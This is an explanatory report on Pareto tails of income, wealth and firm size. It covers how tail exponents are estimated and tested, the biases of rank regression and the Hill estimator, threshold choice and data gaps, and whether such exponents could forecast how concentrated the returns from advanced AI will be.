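# Can the Pareto tails of income and wealth forecast how concentrated the returns from advanced AI will be?

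## Pareto tails, their exponent and what a forecast for AI would predict

In most countries, incomes vary far more among the very rich than among ordinary earners. Above some high income, the number of people who earn more than a given amount falls by roughly the same proportion each time that amount doubles. Economists call this pattern a Pareto tail, after Vilfredo Pareto, and they find something close to it in fortunes and company sizes too. The tail exponent measures how fast the tail thins out, and so how much of its total belongs to the few at the top. If AI systems come to do much of the work that people now do for pay, the owners of those systems will receive the income. A known exponent might let a forecaster estimate how concentrated that income will be.

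Pareto worked from tax records in the 1890s. His figures covered England, Paris, Peru, and several German states and Italian cities, according to *Retrospectives* (Persky, 1992). He plotted the number of people above each income, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and claimed that every place gave a straight line with about the same slope. *Pareto's Law and the Problem of Mathematically Describing the Frequency Distribution* (Macaulay, 1922) sets out the most dogmatic version of the resulting law, in which the slope is about 1.5 in all countries and at all recent times.

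Pareto's straight line has held up better than his claim that its slope is constant. His own estimates of the slope ran from 1.35 for England in 1879–80 to 1.73 for Prussia in 1881, as Atkinson (2016) points out in *Pareto and the upper tail of the income distribution in the UK*. The English figures were tax assessments on trades and professions rather than people's total incomes, and one person could appear several times but a partnership only once. Pareto later retreated from the strong version of his law, warning, in Macaulay's translation, that empirical laws of this kind "have little or no value outside the limits for which they were found". A forecast for an economy full of AI is almost by definition outside those limits.

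### What the exponent measures

Write m for the threshold, the value at which the tail begins. In a Pareto tail, the fraction of units above the threshold that are also larger than x is

(x/m)^(−α)

where α is the tail exponent and the units may be people, households or firms. With α = 1, half the units survive each doubling of x. With α = 2 only a quarter do, and with α = 1.5 about 35%. A lower α therefore means more very large values.

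American income-tax returns for 1914, which Macaulay tabulated by income class, show how this looks in practice.

| Income above | Returns | Left from the row above | Pareto tail with α = 1.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 22,185 | | 22,185 |
| $50,000 | 7,509 | 34% | 7,180 |
| $100,000 | 2,348 | 31% | 2,320 |
| $200,000 | 753 | 32% | 751 |
| $400,000 | 243 | 32% | 243 |

The α in the last column makes the first and last rows match, so only the three rows between them test the fit. They come within 5%. The pattern changes at lower incomes. There were 208,236 returns above $5,000, and 80,788 of them, or 39%, were also above $10,000, which corresponds to an α of about 1.37. Starting the tail at $5,000 would therefore give a lower exponent and make America look more unequal. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that few real distributions follow a power law over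 their whole range, and that the choice of threshold is often a matter of judgement.

A strict Pareto tail has the same α everywhere above the threshold, while an asymptotic one only approaches a fixed α at very large values. Mandelbrot (1960), in *The Pareto-Lévy Law and the Distribution of Income*, called these the "strong" and "weak" Pareto laws and thought the weak law was a much safer claim about incomes. The weak law is harder to forecast with, however, because an α fitted to the observable part of the tail may differ from the α further out.

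Papers also define the exponent differently. Jones (2014), in *Pareto and Piketty*, uses the inverse exponent η = 1/α, which rises with inequality. Newman uses α for the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than the exponent defined above, so Newman's 2.09 for the fortunes of the richest Americans in 2003 is 1.09 in this report's notation.

### From the exponent to the top share

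Suppose a whole population is Pareto, so that everyone has at least m and the formula holds from there up. If α is above 1, integrating over the tail shows that the average among people above any cutoff x is α/(α − 1) times x. With α = 1.5, people above $1 million average $3 million, and people above $10 million average $30 million.

Now let p be the fraction of people above x. Their share of the total is p times their average, divided by the average of the whole population:

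top share = p × [αx/(α − 1)] ÷ [αm/(α − 1)] = p × (x/m)

By the definition of the tail, p = (x/m)^(−α), so x/m = p^(−1/α). Substituting this gives

top share = p^(1 − 1/α)

| α | η | Average above a cutoff, as a multiple of it | Share of top 1% | Share of top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 3 | 21.5% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 6 | 46% | 32% |
| 1.05 | 0.95 | 21 | 80% | 72% |

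The share climbs fastest as α gets close to 1, which will matter a good deal for any forecast in that region.

Strict Pareto tails also repeat themselves. Equitable Growth's *The Pareto distribution and r > g* has a simple example: if the top 1% own 40% of all wealth, then the top 1% of that group own 40% of the group's wealth, so 0.01% of the population own 16% of everything. (The α in this case is about 1.25.)

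These results hold for a whole population only if its entire distribution is Pareto, and *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (Hu, 2026) attaches the same condition to the formula. Where only the top is Pareto, the formula gives shares within the tail. For example, if the tail begins at the richest tenth and α is 1.5, the top 1% of the population are the top tenth of the tail and receive 0.1^(1/3), or 46%, of its income. If the richest tenth receives 35% of all income, the top 1% get 16% of the national total. If the richest tenth receives 60%, the top 1% get 28%, with the same α. A forecaster of national top shares therefore needs to know both α and the tail's share of the total, and AI could change that share without changing α.

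### Exponents of 1 and below, and tails that are not Pareto

At α = 1 the average in the formula becomes infinite. If we divide the tail into bands, each running from some value to twice that value, moving up one band doubles the typical size and multiplies the number of units by 2^(−α), so it multiplies the band's total by 2^(1 − α). When α is above 1, the totals shrink by a constant factor from each band to the next, so their sum is finite. At α = 1 every band holds the same amount, and below 1 each band holds more than the one before, so in both cases the sum over infinitely many bands is infinite.

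Real data always have a finite average. Newman interprets an infinite mean as a sign that the average of one sample is no longer a reliable guide to the next, because it depends so heavily on the few largest values. The top-share formula also fails when the mean is infinite. For AI, this would mean that the concentration of returns depends on what happens to a handful of firms or owners, and on whatever finally stops the largest from growing.

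The case of α near 1 is called Zipf's law, though Newman and some others use the name for power laws in general. In its exact form, the second-largest unit is half as large as the largest, the third-largest is a third as large, and so on. Gabaix (2016), in *Power Laws in Economics*, fitted an exponent of 1.03 to American cities with more than 250,000 people, and the exponent for company sizes is often close to 1 as well. Under an exact Zipf ranking, the share held by the top 1% depends on how many units there are. The largest ten of 1,000 firms would hold 39% of the total, while the largest 10,000 of a million would hold 68%. A Zipf forecast for AI companies would therefore need a forecast of how many there will be.

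The tail may also not be Pareto at all. The usual alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Suppose that logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold starts at the value that marks off the top 1%. Doubling the threshold leaves 38% of those units above it, and the next three doublings leave 34%, 30% and 27% of the units that remained. With a Pareto tail with α = 1.5, every doubling leaves 35%. The two are hard to tell apart over a few doublings with noisy data, but after ten doublings the Pareto tail has about ninety times as many units left.

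Mandelbrot explained why supporters of the lognormal and of the Pareto tail could both produce convincing graphs from the same incomes. The plot that makes a lognormal look straight emphasises a different range of values from the plot that makes a Pareto tail look straight. Theory doesn't settle the matter cleanly either. Wildauer and Heck (2023), in *Was Pareto right?*, show that similar processes can produce both distributions. If wealth is multiplied by a random return every year, it tends towards a lognormal. If a safety net also puts a floor under wealth, or people add savings from their wages, the same process gives an asymptotic Pareto tail. A forecaster who extends today's fit to fortunes many times larger than any that now exist is assuming that one of these processes will generate them.

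### Which returns from AI?

"Returns from AI" can mean at least four quantities: company revenue, company profit, investors' gains, and household income or wealth. A dollar that a business pays for an AI service starts as revenue for the seller and may pass through the other three. The seller's profit is what remains after it pays for chips, electricity and staff, and it can be negative even when revenue is very large. Expected profits raise the value of the seller's shares, and investors' gains depend on the price at which they bought. Household income and wealth also depend on wages and taxes, and a household may own parts of many companies, directly or through pension funds.

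There is no reason to expect one exponent for all four. Jones notes that inequality is much greater among firms, measured by employment, than among incomes, with η near 1 for firms and about 0.6 for American incomes. Exponents can differ widely even for the same households. In Hu's German survey data, the fitted α is 1.6 for wealth and 4.1 for consumption.

Gabaix gives an example of how pay can be less concentrated than firm size. Chief executives' pay rises roughly with the cube root of firm size, so a firm eight times larger pays its chief executive about twice as much. Raising a Pareto variable to the power b divides its exponent by b. If firm size has α = 1, this relationship alone would give executive pay a tail with α = 3, which is far less concentrated. But if founders each keep the same fixed fraction of their companies, their wealth from those stakes has the same tail exponent as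 company size.

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, models the competitive return on robots and other equipment separately from the rent (income beyond what competition would allow) on the intellectual property behind AI. A country that imports its AI pays this rent abroad as a licence fee. The tail measured among that country's households could then be modest because the largest recipients live elsewhere.

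### Three ways to make a forecast

The simplest method is to carry over an exponent from existing data. Gabaix gives rough values of 1.5 for wealth and between 1.5 and 3 for income, so a forecaster might apply 1.5 to the fortunes that AI will create. This assumes that AI returns will reach people through much the same channels as past returns, and that the exponent will not change. But Atkinson's estimates of the income exponent for Britain rise from 1.46 in 1919 to 2.96 in 1979 and then fall back to around 1.75. The exponent for firm sizes may be a better choice, since Jones describes their distribution as surprisingly stable, but using it to predict household incomes requires a further assumption about who owns the firms.

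A forecaster could instead fit an exponent to AI data, such as the revenues of AI companies. The usual tool is the Hill estimator, which computes α from the average logarithmic distance between the largest observations and the threshold. This approach uses evidence about AI itself, but it assumes that the few companies now in the market already form a tail with a stable exponent, and that later entry, failures and mergers will not change that exponent much. An exponent for revenue is also of little use for predicting investors' gains without further assumptions about how the two are related.

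The remaining option is to derive the exponent from a model. In the simplest one that Jones describes, each person's income grows at a constant rate μ until they drop out, and people drop out at a constant rate δ. The few who stay in longest become the richest, which produces a Pareto tail with α = δ/μ. If incomes grow by 4% a year and 6% of people drop out each year, α is 1.5. If AI raised the growth rate to 5% without changing the exit rate, α would fall to 1.2, and the top 1% share under a full Pareto distribution would rise from 21.5% to 46%.

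In principle, only this method can handle an economy unlike any in the data, because the forecaster can change the growth and exit rates to match it. But the method needs the right mechanism and believable values for rates that nobody has yet observed. Wossnig's much larger simulation generates a wealth tail from lasting differences in households' returns, and Wossnig presents its results as conditional comparisons between policies, not point forecasts.

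The formula α = δ/μ also assumes a stationary distribution, one whose overall shape stays the same even as individuals rise and fall within it. Reaching that shape takes many years of steady growth and exit rates, and a fast transition to advanced AI might change both rates again before the tail settles.

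## How a tail exponent is estimated, and where estimates go wrong

Most published tail exponents come from either a regression on ranks or the Hill estimator. Both are simple enough to do by hand. Take eight invented fortunes, all above a threshold of $1 billion:

| Rank | Fortune ($ billion) | Natural log of fortune ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.88 |
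| 4 | 1.9 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

### Regression on ranks

A person's rank is the number of people at least as rich, so in a Pareto tail a plot of log rank against log wealth should be close to a straight line with slope −α, as in Pareto's own graphs. Many economists still fit this line by ordinary least squares. For the eight fortunes the slope is −1.23, so α = 1.23. The fit looks very good, because the line accounts for more than 99.9% of the variation in the log ranks, and regression software would give a standard error (the typical size of the random error in the estimate) of about 0.01.

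Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009) show in *Rank-1/2* that this method gives exponents that are too low on average in small samples. Its reported standard errors are also far too small. The downward bias comes from the top of the ranking. In a Pareto tail, the average gap in log size between the largest and second-largest values is 1/α. The next gap is half as large, and the one after it a third as large as the first. Plain log ranks don't follow this pattern. ln 2 − ln 1 is 0.69 instead of 1, and ln 3 − ln 2 is 0.41 instead of 0.5. Subtracting one half from every rank before taking logs changes these gaps to 1.10 and 0.51, which are much closer to 1 and 0.5. Gabaix and Ibragimov prove that one half is the best shift. With it, the eight fortunes give α = 1.58.

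The standard error is wrong because the software treats the points as independent. Sorting the data makes them dependent, because an unusually large gap halfway up the ranking moves every point above it. The points can so lie close to a line whose slope is badly wrong. The correct standard error is about α√(2/k), where k is the number of observations in the tail. For the eight fortunes it is 0.79.

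Gabaix and Ibragimov tested both corrections on simulated samples of 50 with a true α of 1. The plain regression gave an average estimate of 0.924 and a standard error of 0.024, but the standard deviation of the estimates across samples was 0.185. The corrected method gave an average estimate of 1.011 and a standard error of 0.202, close to the actual standard deviation of 0.199.

Even the corrected standard error assumes that the observations are independent. In another simulation, where each value carried over 80% of the one before it, the plain regression's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.52, but the reported standard error was 0.034. Pooling several years of a rich list creates a similar problem, because mostly the same people appear each year. Fifteen annual lists of 400 names contain far less information than 6,000 independent fortunes would.

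### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator needs only the last column of the table. The logs add up to 5.59, so their average is 0.70. That is the estimate of the inverse exponent η, and α is its reciprocal:

α = k ÷ [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(x_k/m)] = 8 ÷ 5.59 = 1.43

This works because log distances above the threshold m average 1/α in a Pareto tail. The result is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of α that makes the observed data most probable.

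The standard error is α/√k, or 0.51 for the eight fortunes. The range within two standard errors of 1.43 is 0.42 to 2.44, which includes exponents that imply an infinite mean and exponents that imply a fairly equal distribution. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would require about 200 fortunes.

Analysts often have no outside reason to choose a threshold like $1 billion, so they use the smallest observation. That observation's log distance from the threshold is then zero, so they divide by k − 1 instead of k. Santos and Cajueiro (2024), in *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents*, note that this correction makes the estimate of η unbiased. Here it changes α only slightly, to 1.45.

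If the tail is exactly Pareto, the Hill estimator is clearly better, because rank regression needs twice as many observations for the same precision. The argument for regression is that real tails may be only roughly Pareto. Santos and Cajueiro show that the Hill estimator is equivalent to a weighted rank regression that gives the smallest values the most weight. With 10,000 observations, the smallest 20% get about 90% of the weight. These values are closest to the threshold, so they are the most likely to lie outside the true tail. In one simulation, the Pareto tail began at 50, but the estimators used all values above 5. All the estimates were biased, the Hill estimates most of all, and the Hill estimator's relative performance got worse as the samples grew. Santos and Cajueiro recommend using both methods.

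Teulings and Toussaint (2025), in *Top Wealth Is Distributed Weibull, Not Pareto*, see no point in repairing a regression biased by sorting when a consistent estimator, the Hill estimator, is available. They suggest that the main reason economists avoid it is that it predicts top wealth badly. It often gives an α below 1 for billionaires, which implies infinite average wealth. In their view, the assumption of a Pareto tail may be to blame.

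Regression is also more sensitive than the Hill estimator to the largest values. If the largest of the eight fortunes were $12 billion instead of $6 billion, the Hill estimate would fall from 1.43 to 1.27, but the corrected regression estimate would fall from 1.58 to 1.15. This matters because the largest fortune on a rich list is often a journalist's valuation of one person's shares.

One common method is worse than either. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 10,000 values from a tail with α = 1.5 and fitted lines to two kinds of histogram on logarithmic axes. The slopes implied exponents of 0.39 and 0.19. The Hill estimator gave 1.50 and a plain rank regression 1.49. (Their published exponents, like Newman's, are one higher.)

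### How the estimate moves with the threshold

Raising the threshold from $1 billion to $1.5 billion leaves five of the eight fortunes and moves the Hill estimate from 1.43 to 1.70. At $2 billion, three remain and the estimate is 1.68. With so few observations, these changes are well within random error. In large samples, though, an estimate that keeps moving in one direction as the threshold rises is a sign that the tail is not strictly Pareto.

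A lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2 shows the pattern clearly. A very large sample gives these Hill estimates:

| Threshold set to include the top | Hill estimate of α |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.06 |
| 1% | 1.48 |
| 0.1% | 1.81 |
| 0.01% | 2.09 |

None of these estimates is the true exponent, because a lognormal distribution has no tail exponent. An analyst who used only one threshold would still get a plausible number with a small standard error.

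Estimates from real data also often change with the threshold. Santos and Cajueiro estimated η for 2,515 daily movements of the S&P share index. Their estimates were around 0.4 but fell to about one third at the highest thresholds they examined, which means α rose from about 2.5 to about 3.

A threshold that is too low includes values from outside the tail, and one that is too high discards data from the tail. Setting it too low tends to be worse. Clauset and colleagues simulated 5,000 samples that followed a Pareto distribution above 100 and a different distribution below it. The average estimate of the exponent was accurate with the threshold at 100, and its error grew quickly as the threshold was lowered but slowly as it was raised.

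Their remedy is to choose the threshold from the data. For each candidate threshold, the analyst fits α to the values above it and finds the largest gap between the fitted cumulative curve and the actual one, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The analyst then picks the threshold with the smallest distance. In their tests, this worked well with about 1,000 or more observations in the tail. One drawback for forecasting concentration is that the distance depends mostly on values near the threshold, where most of the data are, and hardly at all on the few largest values. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026) reports that some bias remains after this kind of automatic selection in network data, where the values are each node's number of links.

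The choice of threshold can greatly change the estimated exponent. For the 400 richest Americans in 2003, Clauset and colleagues estimated a threshold of $900 million, plus or minus $364 million, and an α of 1.3. Newman used a lower threshold on the same list and got an α of 1.09. If all wealth followed a Pareto distribution, the top 1% would hold 35% of it with an α of 1.3 and 68% with an α of 1.09.

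### Generalised Pareto fits

Another response to drift is to fit a curve that bends near the threshold and straightens out higher up. The generalised Pareto distribution does this with one extra parameter. Valade, Benzaquen and colleagues (2026), in *Wealth Inequality and Planetary Boundaries in a Stylized Agent-Based Model*, use a version in which the fraction of people with wealth above x is

(1 + x/ℓ)^(−α)

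where ℓ sets the scale on which the curve bends. At wealth x, the slope on a log-log plot is α × x/(x + ℓ). From survey data combined with the Forbes list of billionaires, they estimate ℓ at roughly $100,000. The slope is then half of α at $100,000, 90% of it at $900,000 and 99% at $9.9 million. A plain Pareto fit that started at a few hundred thousand dollars would therefore underestimate α.

The extra parameter lets the analyst start lower and use more data, but it also makes α harder to pin down. With the same number of observations, the standard error is 1 + α times that of the Hill estimator, or 2.5 times as large at α = 1.5. The top-share formula changes as well. For this distribution the share of the richest fraction p is

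p × [α × p^(−1/α) − (α − 1)]

With α = 1.5, the top 1% get 32% of the total under the generalised version of the Pareto law, compared with 21.5% when the whole population follows the strict version. The two distributions have the same exponent and differ only lower down, where the generalised version has many people with almost nothing.

### Testing whether the tail is Pareto

An estimator returns a value of α for any data at all, so whether the tail is Pareto needs a test of its own. The procedure that Clauset and colleagues recommend runs as follows:

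1. Fit the threshold and α, and record the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the fit and the data.
2. Generate a large number of artificial samples, perhaps 2,500, that do follow the fitted Pareto tail.
3. Fit each artificial sample afresh and record its distance from its own fit.
4. Find the fraction of artificial samples whose distance is larger than that of the real data. This fraction is the p-value, and if it is 0.1 or less, reject the Pareto tail.

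The refitting in step 3 matters because any sample lies closer to its own best fit than to the distribution that produced it. Without refitting, the distances for the artificial samples would be too large, and bad fits would pass the test.

Passing the test means little if the sample is small. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a Pareto tail, a lognormal and an exponential distribution. All three looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, and the test typically couldn't rule out a Pareto tail for any of them. A list of a few dozen AI companies would be an even smaller sample.

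A lognormal can look straight on a rank plot even though its slope keeps changing. For 100 fortunes from the top 1% of the lognormal in the table above, the slope of the underlying curve starts at 1.33, reaches 1.68 around the tenth-largest fortune and is close to 2 at the largest. About 90 of the points therefore lie where the slope has changed only modestly. The rest of the bend depends on the ten largest fortunes, which have the most random scatter.

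A likelihood-ratio test compares two distributions by how probable the data are under each. If the difference is no larger than chance would produce, the test is inconclusive. Clauset and colleagues applied these methods to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen passed the first test. But the comparison ruled out the lognormal in only one case, and Clauset's team considered the support for a power law good in only one, the word frequencies in *Moby-Dick*. The 2003 list of rich Americans failed the first test, and the comparison with a lognormal was inconclusive.

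When two distributions fit the data about equally well, the choice between them may not matter for describing the data, but Clauset and colleagues warn that it can matter enormously for predictions far beyond the data.

Teulings and Toussaint use a different test on the Forbes billionaire lists for 18 regions from 2001 to 2021. They take the log of each fortune's ratio to the threshold, average the squares of these logs, and divide by twice the square of their average. For a Pareto tail the result should be close to 1, whatever the value of α. They reject the Pareto tail in every region and year with enough billionaires to test. Yet the 2019 rank plots they show for four regions have R² values between 0.95 and 0.99, so the fit of a regression would not have revealed the problem.

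Teulings and Toussaint look at how fast fortunes thin out as log wealth rises. That rate is constant in a Pareto tail and rises roughly linearly in a lognormal one. They find that it rises faster than linearly, which fits a Weibull distribution, whose tail is thinner than any Pareto tail. If they are right, a Pareto fit to billionaires will overstate how much wealth is in the very largest fortunes.

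Clauset and colleagues had compared the same Weibull family of curves, under the name "stretched exponential", with a Pareto tail on the 2003 Forbes list, and the Pareto tail fit much better. But they probably missed the best Weibull fit, which should never be much worse, because a Weibull curve above a threshold can come as close as one likes to a Pareto tail. Teulings and Toussaint argue that random errors in the Forbes figures cannot explain their rejections of the Pareto tail. Those rejections still call for some caution, because if Forbes systematically undervalues or misses the largest hidden fortunes, the tail would look thinner than it is. Wildauer and Heck examine more broadly whether household wealth data have thick tails.

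### Missing, rounded and censored fortunes

A survey of 10,000 households in a country of 40 million reaches one household in 4,000. If 100 of the country's households are billionaires, the survey has about a 2.5% chance of including any of them. Rich households are also less willing to answer. Vermeulen (2018), in *How Fat is the Top Tail of the Wealth Distribution?*, finds that this makes surveys understate the share of wealth at the top.

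Rich lists cover people whom surveys miss, but they have other faults. Thiemann (2015) notes that family-owned firms, foundations and family offices often do not disclose their holdings. Compilers must also decide who owns a family fortune. Frøseth (2026), in *Tax Migration as Social Contagion*, describes 36 recent cases in which heirs to Norwegian fortunes moved abroad with holdings worth about 127 billion kroner in total. The annual list of the 400 richest Norwegians did not show these moves, because the parents or grandparents had kept the voting shares. Frøseth's estimate of α from that list, about 1.3 in every year from 2011 to 2025, therefore applies to fortunes as the list assigns them.

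Rounding and censoring cause further errors. Magazines round their estimates, and statistical offices sometimes replace every value above a limit with the limit itself, to protect privacy. The eight invented fortunes show what such changes can do:

| Change to the data | Hill estimate of α |
|---|---|
| None | 1.43 |
| Largest fortune missing | 1.84 |
| All fortunes rounded to the nearest $1 billion | 1.61 |
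| Fortunes above $3 billion entered as $3 billion | 1.67 |

All three errors make wealth look less concentrated in this example. In general, rounding can push the estimate either way, but losing or capping the largest values always raises α. Capping is the easiest to correct if the analyst knows the limit. The analyst keeps the capped fortunes in the sum of logs but counts only the six known exactly in the numerator, which gives α = 6 ÷ 4.80 = 1.25. A missing fortune is harder to correct for, because nothing in the data shows that it is missing.

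Vermeulen accounts for the missing rich by combining the survey with a rich list and fitting one Pareto tail to both. Each survey household represents many households, while each billionaire on the list represents only one, so a household's rank is the estimated number of households in the country that are at least as rich. Vermeulen then fits a rank regression to all the points, using a version of the one-half correction adapted to these weights. In the simulations, adding only a few extreme fortunes removed the downward bias in top shares. On real data, the method tends to raise estimated concentration where the survey made little or no special effort to include wealthy households. Bach, Thiemann and Zucco (2018) apply the same approach to Germany, France and Spain, and use the fitted tail to fill in the missing people.

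The method relies on the strong assumption that the tail is Pareto throughout. The survey may thin out at a few million euros and the rich list may begin at several hundred million, with almost no data in between. A line through two distant groups of points has a well-defined slope even if the true curve bends in the gap. So the joined data give a better estimate of α if the tail is Pareto, but they are poor evidence that it is.

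### Top shares computed directly from samples

Calculating the richest 1%'s share of wealth directly from a sample avoids the need to estimate α, but the result is too low on average. Taleb and Douady (2014) show this in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, and also show that the bias can persist in enormous samples. They simulated a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, for which the true share of the top 1% is 65.8%.

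| Sample size | Average measured share of the top 1% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.5% |
| 10,000 | 48.6% |
| 100,000 | 53.9% |
| 1 million | 58.1% |
| 10 million | 59.2% |
| 100 million | 60.7% |

When α is near 1, samples understate the top group's share of the total on average, because much of the true share comes from values so extreme that most samples contain none of them. The rare samples that do contain one can't make up for the rest, because an extreme value adds to the total as well as to the top group, and the share can't exceed 100%. Taleb and Douady conjecture that this bias shrinks in proportion to n^(−(α − 1)), where n is the sample size. Halving it would take four times as many observations at α = 1.5 and about a thousand times as many at α = 1.1.

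Merging samples therefore tends to raise measured concentration. If several countries have the same underlying distribution, the top 1% of the combined population will have a larger share, on average, than the top 1% within each country. A growing population or wider survey coverage can likewise look like rising inequality when the underlying process hasn't changed. Taleb and Douady criticize claims about historical trends in wealth on these grounds. The criticism applies less to complete records, which show what the top share was in a given year. They reply that even complete records are only one draw from the process and so reveal little about it, just as one quiet year reveals little about an insurer's risks.

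They suggest estimating the tail's parameters first and calculating the top share from those. This helps because the Hill estimator uses logarithms, so it depends less on whether the sample includes a giant fortune. With 1,000 observations and a true α of 1.1, the standard error is only 0.035. Estimates one standard error either side of the truth imply top shares of about 58% and 75%. Both are much closer to the true share of 65.8% than the 40.5% from direct counting is.

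The improvement comes from assuming that the tail continues with the same α beyond the largest value in the sample. If the true distribution is lognormal or Weibull, the calculated share includes extreme fortunes that will never exist. If the tail is only approximately Pareto, the estimate converges to the right answer very slowly, particularly for α near 1. Uncertainty about α also raises the expected top share, because the share rises faster as α falls. If α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the average share of the top 1% is 30%, while the formula gives 21.5% for the average α of 1.5.

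For some forecasts, though, the lower figure from direct counting is the relevant one. Suppose we want to forecast the share of revenue that the ten largest of 1,000 AI companies will receive, and the companies' revenues follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1. The formula gives 65.8%, which is the top 1%'s share in an unlimited population of companies. With only 1,000 companies, the ten largest would receive 40.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

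## Household data: the tails of income and wealth, and how they have moved

Household records go back more than a century, so they offer the best check on whether an exponent measured at one date predicts concentration at a later one. Recent estimates of the exponent, α, mostly lie between 1.3 and 2.1 for wealth and between 1.5 and 2.5 for income. If all wealth followed a Pareto distribution, the richest 1% would hold nearly four times as large a share with an α of 1.3 as with an α of 2.1. Some of the spread in estimates reflects real differences between countries and periods, but a good deal of it comes from the choice of data, threshold and quantity measured.

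### American survey data

Wildauer and Heck ran an unusually detailed test on the US Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, using all eleven of the three-yearly surveys from 1989 to 2019. The survey's designers use tax data to find wealthy households and include far more of them than a random sample would. The 2019 survey had 698 observations above the 99th percentile of wealth ($11.1 million), and the largest fortune was $1.9 billion. For privacy reasons the public data leave out the Forbes 400, so Wildauer and Heck added 400 to every household's rank before fitting.

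They fitted four curves above a series of thresholds, from the 91st percentile to beyond the 99.9th. Three were the exponential, the lognormal and the strict Pareto. The fourth was a generalised Pareto distribution, in which the fraction of the tail above x is

(1 + (x − m)/σ)^(−α)

where m is the threshold and σ sets the scale. It is an asymptotic Pareto tail, and it becomes a strict one when σ = m. If σ is larger than m, concentration within the tail falls as the threshold rises. If σ is smaller, concentration increases.

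To compare the curves, they used the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which adds up the gaps between the fitted and actual distributions along the whole tail. They could not calculate p-values because the survey does not publish its sampling details, so their results show which of the four curves fits best but not whether that curve would pass a goodness-of-fit test. They repeated every comparison with 999 alternative sets of survey weights to see how much sampling error could change the ranking.

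The generalised Pareto fit both wealth and income better than the strict Pareto at almost every threshold. Above the 97th percentile of wealth, it also fit better than the lognormal in all but one of 120 combinations of year and threshold. The strict Pareto fit wealth worse than the lognormal below the 99th percentile, but better in 57 of 70 combinations above it. For income, the strict Pareto fit better than the lognormal in 87 combinations and worse in 93. Wildauer and Heck conclude that asymptotic tails describe American households from the 91st percentile up, and that a strict tail is an acceptable approximation only for the top 1%.

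Their estimates for wealth in 2019 show why the threshold matters:

| Threshold (percentile) | Wealth at threshold | Observations above it | α, strict Pareto | α, generalised Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91st | $1.4 million | 1,532 | 1.46 | 1.60 |
| 95th | $2.6 million | 1,229 | 1.57 | 1.85 |
| 99th | $11.1 million | 698 | 1.75 | 1.74 |
| 99.9th | $43.5 million | 329 | 1.84 | 1.66 |
| 99.99th | $172.5 million | 86 | 2.30 | 1.70 |

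As the threshold rises, the generalised estimates show no clear trend, but the strict estimates keep increasing. In ten of the eleven surveys, the strict α is higher above the 99.99th percentile than above the 99th. Either a tail thinner than any Pareto tail or a survey that misses some very rich households outside the Forbes 400 would produce this pattern. It is hard to tell which is responsible because there are so few observations at the top.

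The shape of the income tail has also changed over time. In the data from 1989 to 1995, the share of the tail's income that went to its richest tenth rose as the threshold for the tail was raised. From 1998 on, that share mostly fell as the threshold was raised. The pattern for wealth was stable over time. The richest tenth's share of the tail's wealth fell as the threshold was raised to the 99th percentile, then levelled off.

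### Studies that accept and reject strict Pareto tails

Wildauer and Heck also list 18 earlier studies of strict Pareto tails, nearly all of them about wealth. The verdicts depend heavily on how each study judged the fit:

| Method | Accept a strict tail | Inconclusive, or question a rejection | Reject it or prefer another curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs or R² | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Formal tests | 0 | 3 | 5 |
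| Not stated | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Studies reach different conclusions even when they use the same kind of data. Levy and Solomon (1997) and Klass and colleagues (2006) plotted the Forbes 400 and accepted a strict Pareto tail. Brzezinski (2014) applied formal tests to American rich lists and found support for a strict Pareto tail in only seven of 24 years. The formal tests deserve more weight because a curved tail can look almost straight on a rank plot.

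But a rejection of the Pareto tail may be due more to the list than to how wealth is distributed. Capehart (2014) showed that magazines can publish very different figures for the same person. Magazines also round their estimates, so several people may be listed at exactly $500 million and nobody at $476 million. These clusters can count as evidence against a Pareto tail in a formal test. The Forbes 400 also covers only about one order of magnitude of wealth, whereas the data that Wildauer and Heck used cover three.

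The strict Pareto test is also sensitive to how wealth is defined. Adding the same amount to everyone's wealth turns a strict tail into a generalised one with the same α, so a data set could pass or fail depending on whether its compilers count, say, a flat state pension as wealth. For forecasting, it matters more whether α stabilises at high levels of wealth or income. Wildauer and Heck's results for wealth give some evidence that it does, but the results for income give less.

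### Four tails for the same households

In *Consumption, Wealth, and Income Inequality* (2023), Gaillard, Hellwig and colleagues estimated Pareto exponents for consumption, labour income, wealth and capital income. Their data came from the 2005 to 2021 waves of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that records all four for each household. They chose the threshold where each tail begins by minimising the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the data and the fitted Pareto distribution. They also scaled the survey's categories to match the national accounts and used the fitted tail to fill in missing rich households.

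| | α (median) | Tail begins at (2016 dollars) | Top 1% share if all households followed the Pareto law | Surveys that reject a Pareto tail, of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 3.02 | $82,000 | 4.6% | 1 |
| Labour income | 2.30 | $137,000 | 7.4% | 5 |
| Wealth | 1.35 | $785,000 | 30% | 2 |
| Capital income | 1.12 | $9,000 | 61% | 3 |

The adjustments for rich people missing from the data assume a Pareto tail, but the ranking is the same in the unadjusted data, where the exponents are 3.13, 2.50, 1.42 and 1.24. Labour income, wealth and capital income also fall in the same order in the Survey of Consumer Finances and in tax records.

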